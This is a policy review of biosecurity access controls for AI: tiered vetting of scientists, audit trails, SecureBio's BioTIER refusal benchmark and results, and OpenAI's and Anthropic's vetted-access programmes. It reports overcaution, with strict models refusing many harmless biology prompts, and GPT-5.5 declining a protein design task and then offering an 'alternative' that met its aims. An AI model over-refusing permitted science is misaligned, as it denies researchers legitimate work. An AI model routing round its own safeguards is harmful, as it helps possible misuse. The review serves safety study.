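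*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) tested the second method by giving three prediction tools 13 pairs of viral proteins and human receptors that are known to bind. AlphaFold 3 missed six pairs, SpatialPPIv2 missed five and AF3Complex missed four, although many of the pairs were in the tools' training data. Two of the tools failed to predict that the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein binds ACE2, the receptor the virus uses to infect human cells. All three missed four mutated versions of the spike, two of which bind more than ten times as strongly as the original.

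The test was small and included only pairs that bind, so it gives no rate of false alarms. A similarity search would probably have caught the mutated spikes, because they closely resemble a known protein. The results are therefore a reason not to rely on binding predictions alone. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for a research programme on DNA screening, notes more broadly that prediction tools do much worse on rare functions than on common ones, and that the functions that make pathogens dangerous are rare.

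Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, are more optimistic. The group includes researchers from NIST, Microsoft and DNA synthesis companies. They agree that nobody knows how well general prediction will work, but they point out that screening only has to rule out specific harmful functions. They would start with toxins, which scientists understand fairly well, and train a small model to detect each type. They also warn that checking customers cannot replace checking sequences.

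Feldman and colleagues have moved closer to this position. In their February preprint, they described a shift from inspecting content to verifying users. In the April version in *Frontiers in Microbiology*, they describe user checks as a supplement to screening. The three tiers stayed the same, but the new wording fits the evidence better.

### From application to monitoring

A researcher applies for access through their institution, which confirms their identity, decides whether the proposed use is legitimate and checks government exclusion lists, such as the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people. The host keeps a list of institutions whose checks it accepts. It denies access to anyone on the government lists or convicted under biological weapons laws.

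Hosts can ask more of institutions as a tool's risk rises. They might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that already comes with oversight, a good compliance record or an existing relationship. A host could let many institutions use a small protein model but might limit a model that can design whole genomes to those with proven oversight and a clear need. Unlike NTI, Feldman and colleagues do not set out risk levels, so hosts would need ratings from elsewhere, such as the Global Risk Index, one of the sources the paper cites.

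The proposal illustrates the second tier with two users. The first is developing an influenza vaccine and generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The host's software flags the designs and may freeze them until someone reviews them. The reviewer sees that the designs fit the declared project and lets the work continue. The second user has declared a project analysing the genomes of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. If this user generates similar sequences, the mismatch triggers a closer investigation.

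This method works only if the declared purpose is true. Someone who wanted a more dangerous influenza virus could claim to be working on a vaccine, and the reviewer might then approve the same designs. The institution is much more likely than the host to know whether the vaccine project exists, so in this case most of the protection comes from the first tier.

In the third tier, the host tracks warning signs over time, such as repeated flags or unusual patterns of access. When they pass a threshold, a person reviews the account before the host suspends it. The April version adds that the host and institution should investigate repeated flags together where possible, because the institution knows the user's wider research. Feldman and colleagues do not propose specific thresholds and say these will need testing.

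### The comparison with banks

A bank cannot tell from the amount of a payment whether the money came from wages or drug sales. Anti-money-laundering rules therefore require banks to verify their customers, refuse those under sanctions, scrutinize risky ones more closely and monitor transactions. Software raises alerts, and staff investigate them. Feldman and colleagues adapt all these steps to biological AI. They also argue that the checks would be tolerable for scientists, since payment systems handle enormous volumes under similar rules. Their volume is good evidence that checks can work at scale, although it does not show how many criminals the checks stop.

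The comparison with banks is weaker on who does the checking. The law makes banks vet their own customers, whereas AI hosts would join voluntarily and rely on another organisation's judgement. A closer precedent, which Feldman and colleagues also cite, is the Federal Select Agent Program, the US system for controlling dangerous pathogens and toxins. Institutions register with the programme, appoint a responsible official and control who can use the materials, but the US Department of Justice also carries out a security risk assessment of each person. *Know Your Scientist* has no equivalent government check in its basic version, though it suggests that the government could vet people who want the riskiest models.

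Banks also have legal protection when they warn one another about customers. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, explains that registered institutions can share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing without becoming liable. They need a reasonable basis for the suspicion, not proof, and must keep the information secure. The protection still applies under guidance the bureau updated in June 2026, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026). The scheme covers banks, casinos, insurers and other financial businesses, so an AI host that named a suspected researcher to its competitors would not have this protection.

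Banks also have many confirmed cases of money laundering to learn from, while hosts of biological tools have almost no comparable cases. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (Gillum and Moritz, 2025) reports that nobody has documented a confirmed malicious incident even for synthetic DNA, which companies have sold for decades. With so few cases, hosts will find it hard to work out which patterns of use should trigger a review.

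### Shared exclusion lists

Hosts could adopt the framework without new laws by writing it into their terms of service. Users who lie about their purpose or get around safeguards would lose access. If an institution repeatedly vouched for such people, all its researchers could lose access.

A ban by one host would achieve little if the user could go to another, and a host that worries about losing customers may be reluctant to ban anyone. Feldman and colleagues therefore want hosts to share a list of the people and institutions they have excluded. The April version suggests limiting the list to objective categories, such as documented violations of the terms of service or confirmed misrepresentation. This standard is stricter than the one banks use to share suspicions, so it should reduce mistakes.

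Any mistakes that remained would be more serious, because a scientist could lose access to every participating host at once. Feldman and colleagues require human review before a suspension but leave appeals to each host. A shared list would need a shared appeals process. Otherwise, a scientist might win an appeal with one host and remain banned by the others.

Banning a whole institution would also punish people who had done nothing wrong. The threat of a ban should encourage careful vetting, but it could make a university refuse to vouch for anyone who works on viruses, including the influenza vaccine researcher. Gillum and Moritz describe similar behaviour in the oversight of synthetic DNA, where confusing rules lead some people to flag harmless material to avoid liability.

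### Who slips through and who gets shut out

Like NTI's checks, the first tier would not stop a malicious scientist with a genuine job at a trusted university. The February preprint admitted that slow, careful misuse would be hard to detect. The April version replaces this admission with the statement that such misuse carries consequences for a person's reputation and access, though these depend on somebody noticing the misuse. Both versions accept that no access system fully solves the insider problem.

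A government could also set up a fake research institute. Feldman and colleagues reply that financial investigators have found ways to detect even well-resourced criminals who hide behind complicated ownership structures. They see the framework mainly as a way to deter lone actors and do not claim it would stop a determined state.

They expect little extra work for researchers, who already need approval for grants and laboratory protocols and would usually make only one access request. The institution would have more work, because it would assess each project, oversee any outsiders it sponsors and help with investigations. Gillum and Moritz report that university biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professional staff, whose other duties include chemical safety, training and incident response. Many institutions also lack review bodies with enough expertise to judge how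 research could be misused.

Gillum and Moritz warn that, without more support, oversight can become form-signing that leaves the hazards in place. They were writing about DNA, but the same offices could easily end up vetting AI users. If an overworked office approved every employee who applied, approval for the first tier would show little more than where a person works.

Independent scientists would need an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would check the person and project, take responsibility for continuing oversight, and risk its standing if something went wrong. Feldman and colleagues argue that people without an institution have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen, and that most designs are useless without a laboratory to test them. Their argument is convincing for the most dangerous tools, but less so for a self-employed computational biologist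 who wants to study a low-risk protein model and never needs a laboratory.

Such a person may struggle to find a sponsor, because the institution would take on work and risk for little in return. An institution may refuse because it has no staff to spare, but Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal as a possible warning sign. Start-ups would face the same difficulty, though the April version suggests that they could pay an outside organisation to vouch for them, if one emerges. Scientists abroad could also be at a disadvantage, since some of the suggested signs of a trustworthy institution, such as federal funding, are specific to the US. Hosts would need to recognise equivalents in other countries.

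### Tools that no host controls

The framework works only if a host runs the tool. It would suit AlphaProteo, which Google DeepMind offers only to selected researchers, but could not cover ConoDL, whose weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives these two as examples of restricted and open tools. Some tools are both hosted and downloadable. Feldman and colleagues name the AlphaFold website as a service that could adopt their checks, but the checks would not cover downloaded copies of AlphaFold 3.

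Even for hosted tools, the exclusion lists would work only if hosts in many countries took part, under many different legal systems.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that US agencies could use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable models under hosted access. They expect this to slow the spread of dangerous tools but not prevent it. In their 2025 paper, Feldman and Feldman had concluded that governments should prepare to design, test and manufacture treatments quickly after an attack. That preparation would be necessary even if every major host adopted the three tiers.

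### RAND's audit trails

The records in *Know Your Scientist* stay with the host and the institution, so a DNA synthesis company that receives a user's design may not know who made it or why. The RAND paper *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would work across different tools and reveal any tampering. It resembles the design records in NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity*, which also state a design's intended use.

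RAND's version combines three established techniques:

- **Hash chaining** gives each entry a short digital fingerprint and includes the previous entry's fingerprint in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match.
- **Hardware-bound signing** uses a secret key tied to a particular device, so that others can verify which device signed the record.
- **An append-only log** lets people add entries but not quietly change or delete them.

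An audit trail could help investigators trace a suspicious DNA order to the tool used to design the sequence and, with the host's records, to a user and the institution that vouched for that user. It cannot show that a design is safe, because an approved insider could produce a genuine record of a harmful one. Anyone can also copy a sequence without its record, and a missing record would be suspicious only if most legitimate designs came with one.

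Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature and see three bigger obstacles. No organisation has been set up to run the shared system, the requirement would burden some researchers much more than others, and institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them, which is also a problem for institutional vouching. Berke and colleagues want policymakers to work out how to govern the system before spending more on the technology. Meanwhile, groups of DNA synthesis companies could test the system by accepting audit trails voluntarily.

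Some of the software already exists. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens designs and attaches a signed "passport" with the screening result and the user's access tier. The program also has an interface for a service that verifies users' credentials, but no such service is running yet.

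## BioTIER: which biology questions a chatbot should answer for whom

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology questions into three sets according to who should get an answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, proposed the scheme in July 2026. It covers the answers of general-purpose models, whereas *Know Your Scientist* concerns who may use a biological AI tool. The researchers also gave 542 sample questions to 52 models to see which ones the models would answer.

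### The three sets

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer | Topics include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards | Evading DNA synthesis screening, producing pathogens on a large scale |
| Biomedical Dual-Use | 149 | Verified researchers whose institution oversees their work | Isolating and measuring viruses, engineering toxins |
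| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone | Immunology, protein engineering, how vaccines work |

The first two sets contain 398 prompts that a model should decline if it knows nothing about the user. The third tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless questions. It has 24 themes with six prompts each, and ten are deliberately close to what a model should decline, such as the principles of disease surveillance or the history of biological weapons. Marshall and colleagues would also remove the Catastrophe Avoidance material from models' training data.

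BioTIER describes its most restricted set as extremely narrow, but one of the set's 17 themes covers how pathogens that infect mammals escape immunity, including computer predictions of escape mutations. Vaccine developers use EVEscape to make such predictions. A vaccine scientist could get approval to use the data behind them under the Biosecurity Data Levels, but a chatbot following BioTIER would refuse detailed questions about the predictions from anyone. It would still answer anyone's general questions about how viruses evolve.

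The Biomedical Dual-Use set includes pathogens designed to affect some human populations more than others, and it is hard to see why a verified researcher would need help with that. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts' views of risk are partly subjective and expect to revise the sets.

### How the experts wrote the prompts

Fifteen specialists in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity, all with doctorates, wrote every prompt by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. Language models then rated the approved prompts for qualities such as detail and practicality, which helped the team find gaps. The specialists wrote new prompts to fill the gaps, and these went through the same review.

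A model that only reacts to alarming words should do badly on the test, so the specialists varied the tone of the requests from casual to academic, placed some in research scenarios and left the organism out of others.

SecureBio developed the sets with several partners, including RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the two organisations that produced the Global Risk Index. Some AI companies helped fund the work, but Marshall and colleagues state that no funder influenced the prompts or the analysis. SecureBio gives the full set of prompts only to AI developers and verified researchers who apply for it. It also kept some prompts in reserve, which could reveal whether a developer had trained a model on the test.

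### Questions that stay closed to verified researchers

Each prompt has labels, such as the type of organism and the skill the question implies. One label marks questions about select agents (pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates) or agents on the list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. A developer could use this label to have the chatbot refuse these questions even from verified researchers.

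This would shrink the middle tier considerably. The label applies to 92 of the 149 Biomedical Dual-Use prompts, so a developer that followed it fully would open only 57. The label may apply to a smaller share of real questions, because the benchmark includes at least two prompts for every agent it covers.

The rule would be hardest on the scientists with the best credentials. In the United States, people who work with select agents have already passed a government security risk assessment, yet a chatbot would still refuse to discuss the details of their work. Developers could solve this by adding a further tier of access for people who have passed the assessment.

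### What the models refused

Marshall and colleagues tested models from ten developers between April and July 2026. They sent each prompt ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. If the developer's filter blocked a prompt, they counted that as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller language models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer, while general background in place of the requested details counted as a refusal.

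Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of risky prompts. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%, because Anthropic reserves its strongest safeguards for its most capable models. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and the Mistral models about 10%. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

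Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the strictest Claude models, and Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

SecureBio has since tested newer models. Two of its posts, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), give these more recent scores, shown here beside three from the original study:

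| Model | Tested | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | May 2026 | 5.6% | Nearly all |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 66% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November 2026 | About 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November 2026 | About 99% | 56.7% |

Even the strictest models had a gap in their refusals on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. Sonnet 4.6 answered half of the theme's 12 prompts, and 36 of the 52 models answered all 12.

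A malicious user may be able to switch to a more permissive model instead of defeating a strict one. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and only ten prompts were consistently refused by every model. In the original study, no open-weight model refused even half of the risky prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in ability. Someone who fails a company's identity check could therefore take the question to a model that has no check.

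Some open-weight developers now do better. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER scores for 13 open models. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the risky prompts, and Reflection's own Beam refused 64.6%. These scores are not directly comparable with SecureBio's because Reflection used different models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.3% in Reflection's test and 47.1% in the original study.

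Beam refused 62.9% of the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts and 67.3% of the Biomedical Dual-Use ones. A tiered scheme would need the opposite pattern, because the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts are the ones that nobody should get answered. Marshall and colleagues report one combined score for both sets because they tested what an anonymous member of the public would get. Their scores therefore cannot show whether a model could answer the Biomedical Dual-Use prompts for a verified researcher while still refusing the Catastrophe Avoidance ones.

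### Scores that change after release

Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July, weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. Gemini's new refusals came almost entirely from a filter around the model, which suggests that Google had added or tightened one.

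All four models answered about as many harmless prompts as before. Gemini's result is good evidence that a developer can refuse far more risky questions without blocking many more harmless ones.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the risky prompts in early October but only about 80% a month later. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the risky ones. SecureBio attributes both changes to the companies' filters. A score published at a model's release can therefore be out of date within weeks, so a university that chooses a model for its biologists would need to keep checking.

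### What a working biologist can expect

Most models rarely refuse a biologist's ordinary questions, and in July SecureBio called the refusal of legitimate science a minority problem. In November, however, Opus 5.5 was still refusing more than four in ten harmless prompts.

This figure probably overstates the trouble for most biologists, because 60 of the 144 harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary. Marshall and colleagues found that the strictest models mostly refused such prompts. But ten of the 33 harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 usually refused came from ordinary themes, including three of the six prompts on protein engineering. A protein engineer might therefore have found the model frustrating even without asking about a pathogen.

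Developers deliberately block some harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. A classifier sent biology requests to a less capable model, including some that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the margin, which cut these transfers by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

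AI agents can refuse more often when they carry out whole research tasks. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Depending on the combination, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones.

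LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post about the same benchmark, criticizes safeguards that respond to the wording of a request rather than the biology. An agent may refuse a task that contains suspicious keywords but miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. BioTIER's prompts are direct requests for information, so a good score does not mean that a model would notice the hidden hazard.

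### How much an answer would help

BioTIER shows whether a model's default behaviour matches the line experts drew. It does not measure how much harm an answer could do, because a wrong or useless answer counts the same as an accurate one. Marshall and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on the information a user could get. They did not test languages other than English, long conversations or jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), so a determined user might get more than the scores suggest.

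A small trial by Reflection AI illustrates that getting answers from a chatbot does not necessarily make someone more capable. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a model that had refused no more than 35.9% of BioTIER's risky prompts. Experts scored the plans, which nobody carried out. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, much higher than anyone else. The trial was too small to rule out substantial help for a few people, and it did not include people with scientific training, who might have made better use of the answers.

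A refusal can also contain part of an answer. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, the model sometimes declined a protein design task and then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original aims. BioTIER's judges should count such a response as an answer if it contains what the user wanted, but they do not record how much help it gave. *RefusalBench* (2026), another test of biology prompts, argues more broadly that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly.

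### Proving identity and proving intent

The middle set depends on a reliable way to verify researchers, which BioTIER does not provide. Marshall and colleagues note that other fields already check users through their institutions, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun programmes for vetted users, but these face the same problems.

A verified scientist could share a login with a student or an outsider, and the model would then be answering someone whom nobody had checked. Someone could also pose as a scientist. Institutions differ in how they oversee research and in how closely they can monitor it, so approval from one university may mean much less than approval from another.

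The security keys in the Biosecurity Data Levels and the calls to colleagues in NTI's framework would reduce these risks. But a genuine scientist could pass every check and still intend harm, or come to intend it later.

Recent events suggest this problem is real. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five. Anthropic's wording describes what the work could support and doesn't prove that anyone planned a weapon. But a check based only on whether the users were scientists could have approved them all.

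A user's questions are some evidence of intent, though often weak. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug developer and a poisoner might ask a chatbot the same questions about these components. Anthropic warns that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A model may also assume good intent without evidence. In SecureBio's April test, GPT-5.5 said it could help if the user's goal was legitimate, then continued as if the user had shown that it was.

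Because intent is so hard to verify, there is a good case for withholding some answers from everyone. A malicious scientist who passes the checks would still be refused the Catastrophe Avoidance material. Honest specialists would be refused it too, which is easier to justify for advice on evading DNA screening than for the escape predictions that vaccine developers need.

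## What OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted

OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted life scientists more help with biology than they give the public, while keeping some safeguards for everyone. This is broadly what BioTIER recommends. However, the companies run the programmes themselves and have published much less about how they choose users than most of the frameworks would require.

### Access control in the industry's own list

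In mid-2025, AI companies relied much more on monitoring and refusals than on checking who their users were. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published that July, sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five groups:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by filtering its training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains a model to decline harmful requests.
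- Detection and intervention covers classifiers and other monitoring.
- Access control determines who can use a model and which of its abilities they can reach.
- Ecosystem measures help others, such as DNA synthesis companies, to strengthen their own defences.

The Forum also noted how established each safeguard was. Automated monitoring and the standard forms of refusal training appeared in every member company's safety framework, but no form of access control appeared in all of them. Some companies mentioned staged release, which starts with a small group of users, or blocks on users in sanctioned countries. The Forum classed identity checks as experimental. It warned that they slow people down, raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous, and that an impostor could pass with a stolen identity.

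Reserving certain answers for verified researchers, which is the idea behind BioTIER's middle set, was also experimental. The Forum listed it with the monitoring methods rather than under "access control", so the industry's term doesn't cover everything that biosecurity specialists mean by managed access.

### OpenAI's four programmes

In the same month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology under its own safety rules, and activated stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers doing beneficial work, so the company lets some institutions use a less restricted service. It refers to ChatGPT agent's system card (a report on a model's safety tests), which suggests that this programme began in 2025. OpenAI has since added three more:

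| Programme | Who may apply | What OpenAI considers | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security and intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and internal controls | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
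| GPT-Rosalind (April 2026) | Selected enterprise customers, later also some government partners | Research purpose, benefit to human health, security and governance | A model built for life sciences research |
| Rosalind Biodefense (May 2026) | Qualified teams worldwide with a defensive project | The project, responsible use, security and the team's readiness | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through an API |

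The most detailed conditions are in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity and their authority to act for their institution, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The form also covers internal controls, such as a way to report misconduct anonymously, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. This makes the institution clearly responsible for dealing with shared logins, although OpenAI depends on the institution to notice them.

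The approved uses are broad, including vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means research for investors. Independent scientists have no obvious way to get access, because the customer must be an organisation.

OpenAI is less specific about what stays blocked. Under the Special Access Program, it still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or "other acute risks". The Trusted Access terms restrict customers to the activities in their approved application but do not list forbidden topics. A vaccine laboratory therefore can't tell from the terms whether it could get detailed predictions of immune escape, which BioTIER would withhold even from verified researchers.

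The names and boundaries of the programmes have also changed. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* lists the same application requirements as Trusted Access for Biology Research, so it may describe the same programme under an earlier name. The older Special Access Program appears to overlap with both, since it also loosens the limits on OpenAI's models for approved institutions. The main visible difference is that customers apply for it through their OpenAI account representative.

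OpenAI directs organisations to GPT-Rosalind if they want its most capable biology models. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first users.

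A month later, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners working on public health or biodefence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using OpenAI's tools in work on medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to speed up screening of mutant enzymes. CEPI, the vaccine funder, received access for work on epidemic vaccines.

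Rosalind Biodefense is open to academic groups, non-profits and smaller companies that might not otherwise afford the model. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites proposals on subjects such as disease surveillance and epidemic modelling, and gives priority to teams with a clear plan to share their results. Wide sharing makes sense for most defensive tools, but some, such as detailed epidemic models, may need restrictions. OpenAI asks applicants about biosecurity and access controls, so its reviewers could raise this problem before a project starts.

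### Anthropic's one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic releases the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for vetted users. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. Life scientists who want fuller access can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

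Anthropic reached this arrangement in stages. It introduced its stricter ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the research biology abilities of this class of model posed a substantial risk of helping malicious users. In response, it passed higher-risk requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). After Anthropic narrowed the restrictions in August, professional research questions still went to Claude Opus 5.

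A user whose request goes to Opus may still get an answer. Anthropic therefore controls how capable a model the public can use for sensitive biology, as well as which questions the model will answer. BioTIER tests only which questions a model will answer.

The plan for biologists changed too. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access* — 

the headline of a news report that June — refers to the original version. According to that report, Anthropic intended to give selected biologists Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September, the company was offering something narrower. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities", with all other safeguards still in place. Anthropic and the US government had enrolled the first participants by then, and only US organisations could use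 Mythos 5.1. The programme also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards for biology, according to Anthropic.

Tests of Mythos 5.1 show why Anthropic treats molecular design as sensitive. Anthropic gave the model open-source protein design tools and had two outside organisations test its designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound to their target, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. The same skill is valuable in drug development, where finding a molecule that binds strongly is an early step.

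Scientists working outside the sensitive areas may lose very little by using Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.2, instead of Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

In protein design, approved users may benefit more from the looser safeguards than from the stronger model. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new binders, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off.

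 That is one test, and participants in the programme would still have some safeguards, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is introducing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which should suit drug companies with confidential projects.

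### Tiers and criteria compared with the frameworks

NTI's framework has four risk levels, and the Biosecurity Data Levels have five. OpenAI's programmes amount to about three levels: the public service, mainline models with trusted access, and GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic describes one set of looser safeguards for life scientists, which makes two levels. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers so that security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Similar tiers in biology could spare an enzyme designer the checks that a virologist has to pass.

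Google DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaProteo and the AlphaFold 3 weights are a different kind of scheme, because they apply to specialised biological tools rather than a general-purpose model.

Carter and Butchello spell out what evidence would satisfy each check. OpenAI lists the subjects it considers but not the standard an applicant must meet, so two universities with different biosafety arrangements could not tell from the form whether both would qualify. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 lists the programme life scientists should apply to but gives no admission criteria. TrustList advises prospective buyers to find out what the verification programme requires before they apply.

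### Appeals, oversight and missing numbers

The Biosecurity Data Levels would let a scientist appeal to an independent body. *Know Your Scientist* leaves appeals to each host. OpenAI's Trusted Access terms contain no appeals procedure, and they let the company suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version online.

Teams that OpenAI turns down for Rosalind Biodefense can submit a revised proposal, but the company says it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback. Resubmitting could help a team with a vague plan, though it is less useful to a team that OpenAI has wrongly judged to be a security risk, because that team won't know what to correct.

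Outside organisations have a larger role in testing the models than in choosing who can use them. OpenAI works with US and UK government institutes on evaluations before release, but does not describe any outside review of its access decisions. Anthropic developed its life sciences programme with the US government and has worked with it on expanding access. This gives the government some say in access, though Anthropic has not explained how they divide the decisions. A foreign scientist might doubt that the US government is a neutral judge, a concern that came up in NTI's interviews about platforms run by national laboratories.

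*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not cover these chats for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report and downgraded an assessment it had made in February. The contractors were not customers in a verification programme, but the case shows why independent checks matter. A safeguard can be missing for a long time in a part of the service that outsiders cannot inspect.

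On their programme pages, neither company reports how many biology applicants it has had, approved or refused. OpenAI mentions only "the quantity of applications", and Anthropic refers to "a set of vetted organizations". Anthropic has been more open about Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity access scheme, which it extended to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Similar figures for biology, broken down by country and type of institution, would show whether the checks favour large, well-known organisations, as some of NTI's interviewees feared.

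### Influence or resemblance

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites work by people who proposed the frameworks. Its taxonomy cites NTI's 2024 paper on guardrails for a definition of biological tools and for methods of filtering training data, and a 2024 article by Pannu and colleagues for the risk of misuse. These citations show that the Forum had read both works, but not that the companies took the idea of access tiers from them.

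Some of the similarities cannot come from borrowing. OpenAI's Special Access Program already combined fuller answers to dual-use questions with a ban on help with weapons, and it probably began about a year before SecureBio published BioTIER. OpenAI also requires a named person to oversee access, which resembles the institutional checks in *Know Your Scientist*, but the US programme for dangerous pathogens has long required institutions to appoint a responsible official. Companies and academics may have copied the same older systems. The Forum cites controlled access to human genome data as a precedent.

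Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts share a list of excluded users, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a list on its programme pages. An organisation that loses access to GPT-Rosalind might therefore be able to apply for Mythos without Anthropic knowing about the loss.

### Commercial reasons to restrict access

Restricting access can also be good for business. GPT-Rosalind went first to selected enterprise customers, including large drug companies, and the Special Access Program is only for institutions that already have a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore screening the same institutions it sells to. Trusted Access customers must cover certain third-party claims against OpenAI if someone breaks the terms, except for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. A small laboratory may find this requirement harder to accept than a drug company.

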